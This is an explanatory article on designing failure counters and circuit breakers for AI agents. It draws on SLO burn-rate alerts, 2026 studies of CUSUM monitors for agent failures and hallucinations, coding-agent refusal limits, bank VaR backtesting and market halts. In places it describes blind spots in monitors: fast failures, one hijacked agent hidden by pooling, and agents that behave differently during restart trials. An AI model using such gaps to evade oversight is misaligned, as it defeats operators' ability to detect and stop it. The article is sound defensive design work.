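A service level objective (SLO) is a target such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the error rate the target allows. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days, and at 10 it lasts three.

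Google explains its recommended alert design by first showing why simpler ones fail. An alert that triggers whenever the error rate over 10 minutes reaches 0.1% could go off 144 times a day while the service still met its target. A 36-hour window prevents most of those alerts and still detects a complete outage in just over two minutes, but the alert continues for a day and a half after the outage ends.

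Another design alerts only after the error rate has been too high for a full hour without a break. This is a streak rule measured in time, so it has the same weakness that one good reading resets the clock. Google's chart of a similar rule, with a ten-minute wait, shows a service that fails completely for 5 minutes in every 10 and never triggers the alert, although each failure uses almost 12% of the monthly budget. In a continuous outage, the one-hour wait would let the service use 140% of the budget before the alert fired.

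A single burn rate is better, but still leaves a gap. If the alert requires a burn rate of 36 over one hour, a service at 35 never triggers it and exhausts its budget in less than 21 hours. Google therefore recommends four pairs of windows. An alert starts only when the burn rate is above the limit in both windows of a pair:

| Response | Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Share of the 30-day budget used |
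|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call an engineer now | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% |
| Call an engineer now | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% |
| Open a ticket | 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 10% |
| Open a ticket | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% |

The long window shows that the failures have used up enough of the budget to matter, and the short window shows that they are still happening. In Google's example, 15% of requests fail for 10 minutes. The alert starts about 5 minutes after the errors begin and ends 5 minutes after they stop, while the one-hour average stays too high for an hour. *Burn rate alerts* shows that the monitoring company Splunk has adopted the same approach, including Google's suggestion that the short window should be a twelfth of the long one.

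Paired windows would also work for agents, but Google's numbers often wouldn't. If an operator allows an agent to fail 10% of its actions, the burn rate can't go above 10 even when every action fails, so the alert at 14.4 could never trigger. Google gives the same warning about services with a 90% target.

Low volume is a bigger obstacle. In Google's example of a service with 10 requests an hour and a 99.9% target, one failed request produces a burn rate of 100 for that hour (the chapter prints 1,000, apparently by mistake) and uses 13.9% of the monthly error budget. For an agent with 10 actions an hour and an allowed failure rate of 1%, one failure in an hour is a burn rate of 10 and two are 20, so the second failure exceeds the one-hour limit of 14.4. The five-minute window would usually contain one action or none.

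Google suggests generating artificial requests or combining related services into one group. But successful artificial requests can mask failures that affect real users, and the complete failure of one small service may go unnoticed in a large group. For a slow agent, windows of 20 and 240 actions would probably work better than windows of 5 minutes and an hour.

An error budget also measures harm, so a designer who wants to know whether an agent has become unsafe can use the paired windows but still has to weight each failure by how strongly it suggests that the agent is unsafe.

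### Tests on language models and agents in 2026

The theory assumes a stream of clear results long enough for a total to build up. Three studies from 2026 applied it to language models, where that assumption often doesn't hold.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, collected 2,823 runs of AI agents, many with failures that Dubey had introduced deliberately, such as loops, cascading tool errors and drifting away from the goal. The monitor learned from healthy runs what the next step should look like. At each step it measured how surprising the actual step was, subtracted an allowance κ, and added the result to a CUSUM:

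S = max(0, S + surprise − κ).

The circuit breaker kept separate totals for what the agent wrote, how uncertain the model was and what the agent did, and it used the highest of the three to decide when to trip. Averaging them would have understated a problem that appeared in only one.

Dubey compared this monitor with a simpler one that judged each step by itself. In 1,002 runs with deliberate failures, the CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when the run lasted no more than three steps after the failure began, 14 points higher for four to eight steps, and 40 points higher for nine or more. We would expect this pattern from a total that needs time to build up, but the two monitors also measured surprise differently, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

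Many failures happen too quickly to allow that time. In a collection of 1,882 runs from another project, 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of starting. Dubey's monitor caught only 4.8% of the failures in that collection, at a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs.

The monitor also depended heavily on a baseline of normal behavior. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and used it on another with the same tasks and tools, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and barely distinguished them from failed ones. After recalibration on the second model, it ranked a failed run above a healthy one about 88% of the time. A developer who changes the underlying model will therefore probably have to set up the counter again.

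Simple checks did better than the monitor where they applied. Dubey wrote one that recalculated an agent's stated total from the data it had received and another that confirmed the agent had made every required tool call. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false positives in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and wrongly flagged 11 of the healthy runs. On 120 later runs, the checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false positives. These tasks had answers that a program could recalculate, and many agent tasks don't. But if a developer can test for a failure directly, there is little reason to wait for a failure count to build up.

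Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, tested how quickly a monitor can tell that a language model has started making things up. The test used 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contained invented claims that human annotators had marked. Itkin set every detector to average one false trip per 100 tokens of accurate text, a token being a word or part of one:

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the start | Share of starts caught |
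|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token, no memory | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Better score for each token, no memory | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Neural network with a CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |
| Theoretical minimum from Lorden's formula | 1.3 tokens | – |

The CUSUM detector looks almost three times as fast as the linear one, mostly because it scores each token better. Itkin attributed about 13 tokens of the reduction in delay to the better score and 4.5 to adding the scores up. For a failure counter, this suggests improving how well the system recognises individual failures before refining its memory.

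The average delays also leave out the cases that each detector missed, and the fastest detector missed the most. When Itkin counted every miss as the longest possible delay, the averages rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. One false trip per 100 tokens is also frequent for texts that averaged about 120 tokens, since it means roughly one in every accurate text.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, compared five detectors on 100-turn dialogues, 30 for each of three models. The models had to keep track of things like a budget or a warehouse's stock. The detectors were the CUSUM; Page–Hinkley, a close relative of it; EWMA, an exponentially weighted average; DDM, which compares the error rate with its lowest level so far; and ADWIN, a window that shortens itself when its older and newer parts differ.

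When the models had to rely on the conversation so far, their accuracy dropped from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, too early for any detector to establish a baseline. Şenol then kept accuracy high by giving the models a correct summary of the situation at every turn, and made the questions harder at planned points. A CUSUM on the average accuracy of the last 20 turns detected 6 of 18 planned changes for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B.

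The monitor's design was partly to blame. It averaged 20 turns before passing anything to the CUSUM and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't trip before turn 40, though some changes came at turn 34. Şenol later applied a CUSUM directly to the individual results, using the first 30 turns as the baseline. It caught 13 of 18 changes for GPT-4o-mini with no false trips in 12 unchanged dialogues, and 14 of 18 for Llama-3 70B with 3 false trips. Şenol chose this version after seeing the earlier results, so it needs testing on new data. Still, smoothing the results first plausibly causes delay, since a CUSUM already carries past results forward.

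Even a well-designed detector can find only large falls in accuracy from one dialogue. Şenol calculated that a single check of a 20-turn window can reliably detect a fall from 80% accuracy only if the fall is at least 24 percentage points. In simulations of the detectors, which have to check again every turn, one dialogue was enough to detect only a fall of about 50 points. Pooling six dialogues reduced the smallest detectable fall to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10.

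Pooling sessions gives a counter more results without a longer wait, but it works only when the sessions deteriorate together, as Şenol's did by design. A bad model update would affect many sessions at once, but if an attacker takes over one agent in eighteen, the successes of the other seventeen will keep the total down.

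## Setting the threshold

Before using a threshold, a designer can calculate how often it would trip falsely at a normal failure rate and how often it would miss a pattern at an unacceptable one. The limits in Codex and Claude Code are convenient examples for practicing this calculation. Bank supervisors have published the same kind of calculation for a limit on the errors that banks' risk models make.

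### Checking the coding agents' limits on paper

Every figure in this part is a calculation from assumed refusal rates, not a measurement of either product.

Codex ends a turn after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. The reviewer refused about 1% of requests in the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, so 1% is a reasonable first guess at the normal rate. If refusals are independent, the chance that three given consecutive reviews all end in refusal is 0.01³, or one in a million. A turn of 50 reviews contains 48 such runs, so the chance of a false trip is about 5 in 100,000.

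Refusals are unlikely to be independent, though, because after a refusal the agent usually still has the same job to do. If each refusal raises the chance of another on the next review to 50%, one refusal in four starts a streak of three, and the chance of a false trip in 50 reviews is about 11%.

Part of this increase comes from the overall refusal rate nearly doubling to 2%. If first refusals become rare enough to keep the overall rate at 1%, the chance is still about 1 in 17. That is more than a thousand times the figure for independent refusals, so the average rate alone is a poor predictor of how often a streak rule will trigger.

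For a total, the chance of at least k refusals in n reviews, when each review has an independent chance p of ending in refusal, is

P = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviews out of n. The table gives the chance of a trip in a single turn of 50 reviews, for Codex's limit of 10 and three lower ones. In the clustered column, the overall refusal rate is still 1%, but each refusal has a 50% chance of leading straight to another.

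| Refusals in 50 that cause a trip | Healthy agent, independent refusals | Healthy agent, clustered refusals | Refusal rate up to 10% | Up to 20% | Up to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 6.7% | 89% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 3.6% | 75% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 5 | 0.015% | 1.9% | 57% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 10 | Less than one in a billion | 0.1% | 2% | 56% | 96% |

Codex's limit of 10 would catch only 2% of turns in which the refusal rate had risen from 1% to 10%. The streak rule would catch about 4% of them, so even together the two rules would usually miss the change. They would almost always catch a rise to 30%.

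If refusals were independent, a limit of 4 would catch 75% of the turns with a 10% refusal rate and trip falsely in about 1 healthy turn in 600. When refusals are clustered, it trips falsely in about 1 healthy turn in 28, while a limit of 10 does so in only about 1 in 1,000. A limit that looks needlessly high under the assumption of independence may therefore be sensible for an agent whose refusals come in groups.

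The total has more chances to trip in a longer turn, because each new review creates a slightly different window. But only 7.2% of actions in the OpenAI snapshot needed a review, and at that rate 50 reviews cover about 700 actions. A moderate deterioration could continue for hundreds of actions before the total tripped.

Claude Code's session limit has a different weakness. Like any lifetime limit, it is more likely to trip by mistake the longer a session runs. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured, mistaken refusals alone bring the total to 20 after about 5,000 calls on average. About 2% of healthy sessions would reach that total within 3,000 calls and about half within 5,000. Doubling the limit to 40 would only move the average to 10,000 calls. A designer therefore can't choose a good lifetime limit without knowing how long sessions last.

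### How supervisors test banks' risk models

Large banks can use their own models to estimate how much they might lose on the shares, bonds and other assets they trade. Supervisors use the estimates to decide how much capital a bank needs to absorb losses. A model that understates risk saves the bank money, so supervisors need a way to detect such models.

A bank's value at risk, or VaR, is a loss that it should exceed only rarely. If its one-day VaR at the 99% level is £10 million, it should lose more than that on about 1 trading day in 100. A day when the loss exceeds the VaR is called an exception. Backtesting means comparing past losses with the VaR model's estimates.

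The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards. Its *Internal models approach* requires a bank to count its exceptions over the last 250 trading days, about a year. A correct model produces 2.5 exceptions on average in that time. The bank makes one count using its actual trading results and another using hypothetical results, which assume that it held the previous evening's positions all day, and the higher count applies. A day on which the bank can't calculate its loss or its VaR also counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data.

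The count puts the bank's model in one of three zones and sets a multiplier for the capital requirement that the model produces:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

Ten exceptions therefore raise this part of the requirement by a third, and in the red zone the supervisor can also forbid the bank to use the model. Individual trading desks have a separate limit. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in 12 months, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, loses permission to use its own model, and the bank must then calculate that desk's capital with the regulators' standardised method.

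### The Committee's error table

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* includes a table of the errors that each possible limit would produce. The figures are binomial probabilities, from the same formula as for Codex's total, and they assume that each day is independent. This selection covers a correct model and models that produce two, three or five times the intended number of exceptions:

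| Exceptions needed to reject a model | Correct model rejected | Model with twice the exceptions accepted | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% | Under 0.1% |
| 5 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

A correct model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time, and a model with twice the intended exception rate stays in it about 44% of the time. Rejecting every model with three or more exceptions would catch most of those bad models but also reject nearly half of the correct ones. The Committee concluded that no single limit keeps both errors low, so it created an amber zone. Either kind of model could produce a result there, so before acting, the supervisor should encourage the bank to provide more information.

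The Committee also tried to match the multiplier to the likely size of the model's error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model's VaR covers losses on 98% of days instead of 99%. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the VaR would have to be about 13% higher to restore 99% coverage, which matches the increase in the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70. For ten exceptions, the same calculation gives 33%, which matches the increase from 1.50 to 2.00. The Committee warned that real losses often have "fat tails", with more extreme results than a normal distribution predicts, and that larger increases may be necessary in those cases.

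The amber zone begins at five exceptions, the smallest number for which a correct model has at least a 95% probability of producing that many or fewer. The false-trip rate is 10.8%, not the 5% that this definition might suggest, because the 95.88% probability of five or fewer exceptions includes results of exactly five, which are already in the amber zone. To get a false-trip rate below 5%, a designer would have to start the zone at six exceptions, where the rate is 4.1%.

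The 10.8% is also the rate for one bank at one time, and a rate that seems acceptable for one system can produce too many false trips across many. If nine banks all had correct models and independent results, at least one would be in the amber zone 64% of the time. A company that ran a separate counter for each of 1,000 healthy agents, with the same error rate, would have about 108 of them over the limit.

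The limit for trading desks avoids most false trips but misses more faulty models. Under the 99% test alone, a desk with five times the intended exceptions keeps its model 52% of the time. The 97.5% test should catch some of those desks.

Like the simple calculation for Codex, the Committee's table understates the chance of a false trip if failures cluster. Suppose a model has the correct average of 2.5 exceptions a year, but they come in bursts of varying length that average three days. The chance of leaving the green zone roughly doubles, from 11% to about 21%, and the chance of reaching the red zone rises from 0.03% to about 5%. Clustering increases false trips by the largest factor at high thresholds, where they are supposed to be very rare.

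### March 2020

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, prices in many markets moved sharply at the same time. Federal Reserve staff (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021, *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*) counted 57 exceptions in the first quarter at nine systemically important US banks, an average of 6.3 each. If exceptions were independent, a bank with a correct model would have six or more in about 4 quarters out of 100,000. Credit trading contributed to 50 of the 57 exceptions and interest-rate trading to 32, so the banks were probably losing money on many of the same market moves.

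Risk.net's *Systemic US banks incurred 42 VAR breaches in Q1* gave a lower total for a slightly different group of banks. Breaches per bank ranged from none at BNY Mellon to eight at Wells Fargo. The two totals may also be based on different definitions of a loss.

An older scale, in force at the time, set a multiplier of 3 for up to four exceptions, rising to 4 for ten or more. Abboud and colleagues estimated the effect of the extra exceptions on US banks' capital requirements at about $3.3 billion, or 9% of the market-risk capital that banks would have needed without relief.

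In March and April 2020, US regulators let banks keep the multiplier that had applied on 31 December 2019 (OCC, 2020). They then collected data on the causes of the exceptions and decided to exclude every exception from 6 to 27 March. They still counted exceptions outside those dates, which generally came from month-end changes in valuations or from risks specific to one bank.

British and European supervisors offset the higher multiplier by lowering another part of the capital calculation. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020) gives the example of a British bank that goes from 4 exceptions to 10, which raises its model-based requirement from 1,000 to 1,333. The bank can then reduce a separate charge, for risks that its VaR model leaves out, from 400 to 67, so the total stays at 1,400. The European Central Bank reduced a second multiplier,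 which supervisors set by judgment, to make up for the increase in the automatic one. According to the ECB (2020), this would help banks keep markets supplied with buyers and sellers.

### Whether the relief was justified

The argument for relief is that the count no longer measured the quality of the models. Abboud and colleagues tested this by running several standard models over the same quarter on a simple portfolio of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best model, which updated its volatility estimate daily, still had six exceptions. That was close to the banks' own average and would have put an excellent model in the amber zone.

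Supervisors also worried about making the crisis worse. Demanding more capital when banks are losing money can push them to lend and trade less, an effect economists call procyclicality. Lazar and Zhang, in *Market Risk Measurement*, argued that so many exceptions normally lead to excessive capital requirements. ISDA (2020), the trade association for derivatives markets, made a similar case on the banks' side. It reported that risk-weighted assets for market risk, which determine the capital requirement, rose by 22% in the first quarter, partly because of the exceptions.

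Some indirect evidence supports the concern about lending. The Basel Committee's *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms* found that banks with less capital above their requirements lent less during the pandemic. But most banks had plenty of spare capital, and the study covered spare capital in general, not backtesting, so it can't show how much lending an extra $3.3 billion in requirements would have prevented.

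The same replay is also evidence that the market wasn't the only cause. The volatility model had nine exceptions when it kept its settings from 2019, and eleven when its data were also a week old. Simpler models based on the past year's returns had nine. All these models faced the same shock, so the difference between six and eleven came from how quickly they adapted. The banks' average may also make their models look better than they were. Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that banks tend to set VaR cautiously, which would have prevented some exceptions.

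Another study suggests that the banks' models did adapt too slowly. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) found that exceptions in the previous ten business days helped predict new ones, especially during the crisis. A model that fully used the available information would have raised its VaR after the first few large losses, and past exceptions would then have predicted little. A market shock can excuse the first exception more easily than later ones, but even the best model in the replay had six, so it would be unfair to blame the banks for all the later ones.

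A stronger objection applies even if the models were as good as possible. Six losses above the VaR within a few weeks mean that the bank's trading was riskier than its VaR implied, whatever the reason. The cause of the exceptions is essential if the multiplier exists to penalise bad models, but it shouldn't matter if the multiplier exists to cover underestimated risk. Abboud and colleagues mostly treat the multiplier as a penalty for bad models, and add that the largest banks made money on their trading overall in March because profits on new positions outweighed losses on existing ones. But profitable banks could also have afforded the extra capital more easily.

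Relief was probably right, since the rule was meant to improve models and the penalty would have fallen on good and bad ones alike. But excluding every exception between two dates was too crude, because it also excused banks with slow models. Running a good standard model on each bank's own portfolio over the same period, and excluding only as many exceptions as that model had, would have been more informative. If the standard model had six exceptions, a bank with eleven would still have to account for five.

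Later rules moved closer to judging each case. The PRA ended the general offset on 30 September 2020 and told banks to apply to have particular exceptions excluded (*Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions*, 2020). The European Union law behind this change applied to exceptions from 2020 and 2021, and let supervisors exclude one only if it hadn't resulted from a deficiency in the bank's model (Better Regulation, *Article 500c Exclusion of overshootings from the calculation of the back-testing addend*, 2020).

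An operator of AI agents could face the same problem if a faulty update to a reviewer caused refusals in hundreds of sessions in one morning. It would help to decide in advance who can set those refusals aside and what evidence they need. Otherwise people will have to make up the rule while the agents are stopped, when they will be strongly tempted to excuse everything.

### A procedure for choosing the limit

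A designer can choose a limit by estimating the normal failure rate, measuring how much failures cluster, and estimating the harm from false alarms and from missed problems. The designer can then test the limit against past records and run the rule for a while without enforcing it.

Banks know their normal failure rate in advance, because a VaR at the 99% level is supposed to fail on 1% of days. An agent has no preset rate, so its developer has to measure one. Seven refusals in 720 reviews give an estimate of 1%, but with so few refusals the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2%. With a limit of 4 refusals in 50 reviews, the false-trip rate is about 1 turn in 20,000 at the low end of that range and 1 in 56 at the high end, even if refusals are independent. Estimating the rate to within about 20% takes about 100 refusals, or 10,000 reviews at a 1% rate, and more if refusals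 are clustered.

The measurements also need to come from periods when the agent was working acceptably. If the records include an undetected fault, the normal rate will look too high, and the designer will set a limit too high to catch the same fault. Different kinds of work may need separate estimates.

To measure clustering, the developer can compare the refusal rate immediately after a refusal with the overall rate. The 2023 study of banks' models similarly tested whether recent exceptions predicted new ones. This comparison also needs a lot of data. Even if none of the seven refusals in OpenAI's snapshot had been followed immediately by another, the true chance of a refusal right after a refusal could still be as high as 35%.

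Another check is to count the refusals in each block of 50 reviews and compare the variance of those counts with their average. If refusals are independent, the two should be about equal. In the clustered example above, the variance would be nearly three times the average. The developer should also look for days when many sessions had refusals.

If failures cluster, the binomial formula will underestimate false trips at high limits. A safer method is to simulate the counter by drawing whole sessions at random from the records, which keeps each cluster intact. Drawing single reviews would break up the clusters and give the same underestimate as the formula.

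The right limit depends on how many false trips the operator would accept to catch one more real deterioration. Suppose that for every 100,000 healthy turns of 50 reviews there are 100 in which the refusal rate has risen to 10%. Lowering the limit from 5 refusals to 4 catches 18 more of those 100. It also causes about 145 more false trips if refusals are independent, or about 1,700 more if they cluster as in the table. The lower limit is worth having if missing a deterioration is worse than about 8 false trips in the first case, or about 90 in the second.

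A false trip may waste two minutes if somebody is at the screen, but a whole night if the agent is working unattended. The same limit is unlikely to suit both situations, even if the agent and its failure rate are identical.

Anthropic faced a similar trade-off with its reviewer. The fast first stage of its classifier missed 6.6% of overeager actions, compared with 17% for the full system, but blocked far more harmless ones. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, using the first stage alone would catch about one more of them and wrongly block about 800 more harmless actions. Anthropic evidently thought the extra catch didn't justify the interruptions for a coding assistant. For an agent with access to a production database, 800 interruptions might be acceptable if they prevented one disaster.

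The next step is to replay past records through the rule. Similarly, the Basel Committee requires banks to report on a year of backtesting before a supervisor approves a model. A developer can run each recorded session through several candidate limits and count how often each one trips in healthy sessions and in sessions with known problems. The rule should use only the information available at each moment. In the replay of March 2020, week-old data made a clear difference to the results.

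It is better to choose the limit using half of the records and test it on the other half, because a limit chosen to fit past incidents will always look good on those incidents. Even if a rule never trips in 1,000 healthy turns, the true false-trip rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 in every 100,000 turns.

Past records may include too few real deteriorations to estimate how many the rule would miss. The developer can add some deliberately, as Dubey did with loops and tool errors. But replaying records can't show how an agent would have responded if the breaker had tripped. If the breaker had stopped an agent after its third refusal, the agent might have avoided the next seven, or it might have resumed and run into them anyway.

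Finally, the developer can run the rule on live work without letting it stop anything. Each time the total reaches the limit, the system records a trip and the agent carries on under its existing safeguards. Somebody then decides which trips were false. They also need to examine a sample of sessions that didn't trip to learn what the rule missed. Britain's PRA did something similar during the relief of 2020, when it expected banks to keep monitoring and analysing their exceptions even though the higher multiplier had no net effect.

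This trial needs to be long enough to test the prediction. At a predicted false-trip rate of 0.16%, the developer should expect 16 false trips in 10,000 healthy turns. If the trial produces 300, the refusals are probably clustered or the estimate of the normal rate was wrong, and the developer can correct the limit before it interrupts anyone's work.

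## Deciding what a trip does and how the system restarts

When the total reaches the threshold, the system's response can range from writing a line in a log to shutting down. Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and bank supervisors raise a bank's capital requirement before they forbid its model. The right response depends on how strong the evidence is that something is wrong, and on how much harm it would do to interrupt a healthy system.

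### Six responses and their costs

Suppose an unsafe agent would do £100,000 of damage if nobody interfered. Each response costs something to use and leaves some of that damage possible. If p is the chance that the agent is unsafe, the expected cost of a response is

cost of the response + p × damage still possible.

The table uses invented figures to show when each response is the cheapest:

| Response | Cost of using it | Damage still possible | Cheapest when p is |
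|---|---|---|---|
| Log the trip | £0 | £100,000 | Below 0.1% |
| Warn the operator | £20 | £80,000 | 0.1% to 0.4% |
| Slow the agent down | £100 | £60,000 | 0.4% to 1% |
| Require approval for each action | £300 | £40,000 | 1% to 4% |
| Freeze permissions | £1,500 | £10,000 | 4% to 35% |
| Stop the agent | £5,000 | £0 | Above 35% |

In an earlier example, an agent with six failures in a week had a 41% chance of being defective. Stopping it costs £5,000, while freezing its permissions has an expected cost of £5,600, so stopping is better. If the agent could do only £10,000 of damage and the other figures shrank in proportion, but stopping still cost £5,000, freezing would be better because its expected cost would be about £1,900.

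The example also assumed that 5% of agents are defective before they have failed at anything. By these figures, a new agent that could do £100,000 of damage should start with its permissions frozen, which is a reason to give new agents less access, whatever failures the counter later records.

The approval row's assumption that people prevent 60% of the damage is probably too optimistic, since the testers in Anthropic's study rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If approval left £86,000 of damage possible, it would never be the cheapest response, and the operator should go straight from slowing the agent down to freezing its permissions.

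If the total is a budget for harm, only a response that prevents further losses is any use once the agent has spent it.

The kind of failure can matter as much as the total. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends automated investigation for performance problems, human review for unusual behaviour and immediate escalation for anything related to security. It warns that treating every anomaly as equally urgent leads staff to ignore the real ones.

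### Software breakers that restart themselves

The software engineer Michael Nygard popularised the circuit breaker among programmers in the 2007 book *Release It!*. The pattern protects a program that depends on another one. An online shop, for example, may call a payment service for every order. If the payment service hangs, orders waiting for a reply can use up the shop's connections until the whole shop fails. The breaker sits between the two programs and blocks calls that will probably fail.

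A circuit breaker has three states, which take their names from electrical circuits. When closed, it lets calls through and records the results. When open, it rejects every call immediately. After a wait, it becomes half-open and lets a few calls through as a test, then closes or opens again depending on the results.

Resilience4j's *CircuitBreaker*, the documentation for a widely used Java library, gives default settings for each step. The breaker looks at the last 100 calls and opens if at least 50% failed. It stays open for 60 seconds and then allows 10 trial calls. Suppose the shop makes two calls a second, every call has succeeded so far, and the payment service suddenly starts rejecting all of them:

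| Time since the fault began | What happens |
|---|---|
| 25 seconds | The 50th failure brings the failure rate to 50%, and the breaker opens |
| 25 to 85 seconds | The breaker rejects about 120 calls without trying the payment service |
| 85 seconds | The next call makes the breaker half-open, and the trial begins |
| 90 seconds | All 10 trial calls have finished |

If five or more of the trial calls fail, the breaker opens for another 60 seconds. If four or fewer fail, it closes and starts with an empty window. By default, it can't calculate a failure rate until the window holds 100 calls. So if the payment service passes the trial and then breaks down completely, the breaker allows 100 failures before it opens again, twice as many as the first time.

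The trial is also fairly easy to pass. A service that still fails half its calls passes 38% of the time. One that fails 70% passes only about 5% of the time, but the breaker tries again roughly every 65 seconds, so on average it closes by chance after about 23 minutes. Helidon's *CircuitBreaker (faulttolerance) Configuration* describes another Java library with looser settings. Helidon's breaker opens at a 60% error rate, waits only 5 seconds and by default needs one successful call to close.

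These settings are reasonable for a payment service, where a mistaken restart causes a few more failed calls. They would be poor for an AI agent whose failure rate had risen from 1% to 10%. The breaker would almost never open, and if it did, the agent would pass the ten-call trial 99.8% of the time. Even if the trial required ten successes out of ten, the agent would pass 35% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would require 29 successes in a row, which an agent with the original 1% failure rate would manage only about 75% of the time.

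Resilience4j can also record results without ever opening the breaker, which suits a trial run like the one described earlier. An operator can also force the breaker to stay open.

### Restart by a person

Automatic restart works when the cause is likely to go away by itself. An overloaded server often recovers once the calls stop, but an agent with a badly worded instruction will still have that instruction after 60 seconds, and an agent that an attacker has taken over will still be under the attacker's control. Trial calls are also a reliable test only if the system behaves the same way during the trial as it will afterwards, which is safer to assume of a payment service than of an agent that can tell it is being tested.

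Electricity companies combine the two methods. When a branch touches a power line, an automatic switch cuts the current and reconnects it shortly afterwards, because most faults of this kind are brief. If the fault is still there after a few attempts, the switch stays open until a crew has inspected the line. An operator of agents could do the same by allowing one automatic restart a day and requiring a person to restart the system after the second trip.

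A person who restarts the agent manually needs something to check, or they will click through the request without thinking. At a minimum, someone should be able to name the cause of the failures and show that the agent now handles the same situation correctly. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends that several people authorise the return of an isolated agent, to prevent a premature restart. That seems worthwhile after a suspected break-in, but excessive when an agent failed to find a file.

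### What halts do to stock markets

Stock exchanges have far more experience than AI companies at stopping a service that many people depend on. US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close, unless this happens in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

These halts respond to a single fall in price, not to a sum of failures. If the index dropped 3% a day for five days, it would lose about 14% without triggering any of them. The halts are therefore evidence about what happens when a system stops, or when people expect it to stop, but not about how to count failures.

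The case for halting trading is that investors sometimes sell mainly because others are selling. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare this to a bank run and say that halts are the standard tool for containing it but are poorly understood. A halt gives investors time to check whether there is bad news, and buyers time to arrive.

In March 2020 the 7% halt stopped trading on four days. The S&P 500 ended those days down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%, and the 13% halt never came into effect. A working group of exchanges and brokers concluded in 2021 that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. That is plausible, but the exchanges were judging their own mechanism, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, asked in an interview with MIT Sloan whether it was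 necessary to stop the market so often during a genuine economic shock.

China's experience was much worse. Its breaker took effect on 4 January 2016 and stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Both limits tripped that day and again on 7 January. Each time, prices fell from the first limit to the second within minutes of trading resuming. The regulator withdrew the breaker after four trading days. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues also judged the two halts a failure.

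### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

One explanation for the Chinese failure is that investors who expect a halt hurry to sell before it begins. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in theory that a halt can make prices swing more by causing traders to act sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect because the price seems to be drawn towards the limit.

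*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a fuller model, in which optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy shares. While the market is open, an optimist can sell shares to repay the loan if prices drop. Optimists can't do this during a halt, so they have to reduce their borrowing before it starts. They do so by selling shares to pessimists, who will only buy them at a lower price. The same piece of bad news therefore moves the price further as the limit gets closer.

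More volatile prices are more likely to reach the limit, as Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) had already concluded in an earlier draft. Suppose the index is 2 percentage points above the limit and typically moves by 2% in the time left that day. In a standard random-walk calculation, the chance of a halt is about 32%. If nervousness about the halt increases the typical movement to 3%, the chance rises to about 50%.

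The same calculation suggests that China put its limits too close together. After the 5% halt, the market was only 2 percentage points from closing for the day. In the United States, the second limit is 6 points beyond the first, and the chance of reaching it after the first halt would be about 0.3% with a typical movement of 2%, or 5% with a movement of 3%. A designer with several thresholds should leave enough room between them for the first response to have an effect.

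Chen and colleagues report that market data support their predictions of greater volatility and heavier trading near the limit. This evidence is hard to interpret because markets rarely come close to a halt without alarming news, which also increases volatility and trading. In their model, halts can make investors worse off if people trade mainly to share risk, but better off if irrational speculation is driving the market.

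A 2007 study of the Spanish stock exchange by David Abad and Roberto Pascual found evidence against the magnet effect. A share that reaches its price limit there moves into a short auction instead of a full halt, and traders showed no sign of rushing to trade before the limit. People have less reason to avoid a mild response, so the Spanish result may be compatible with the Chinese one. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a different remedy, a halt triggered by the price's volatility instead of the size of its fall, and finds in a theoretical model that this reduces the effect.

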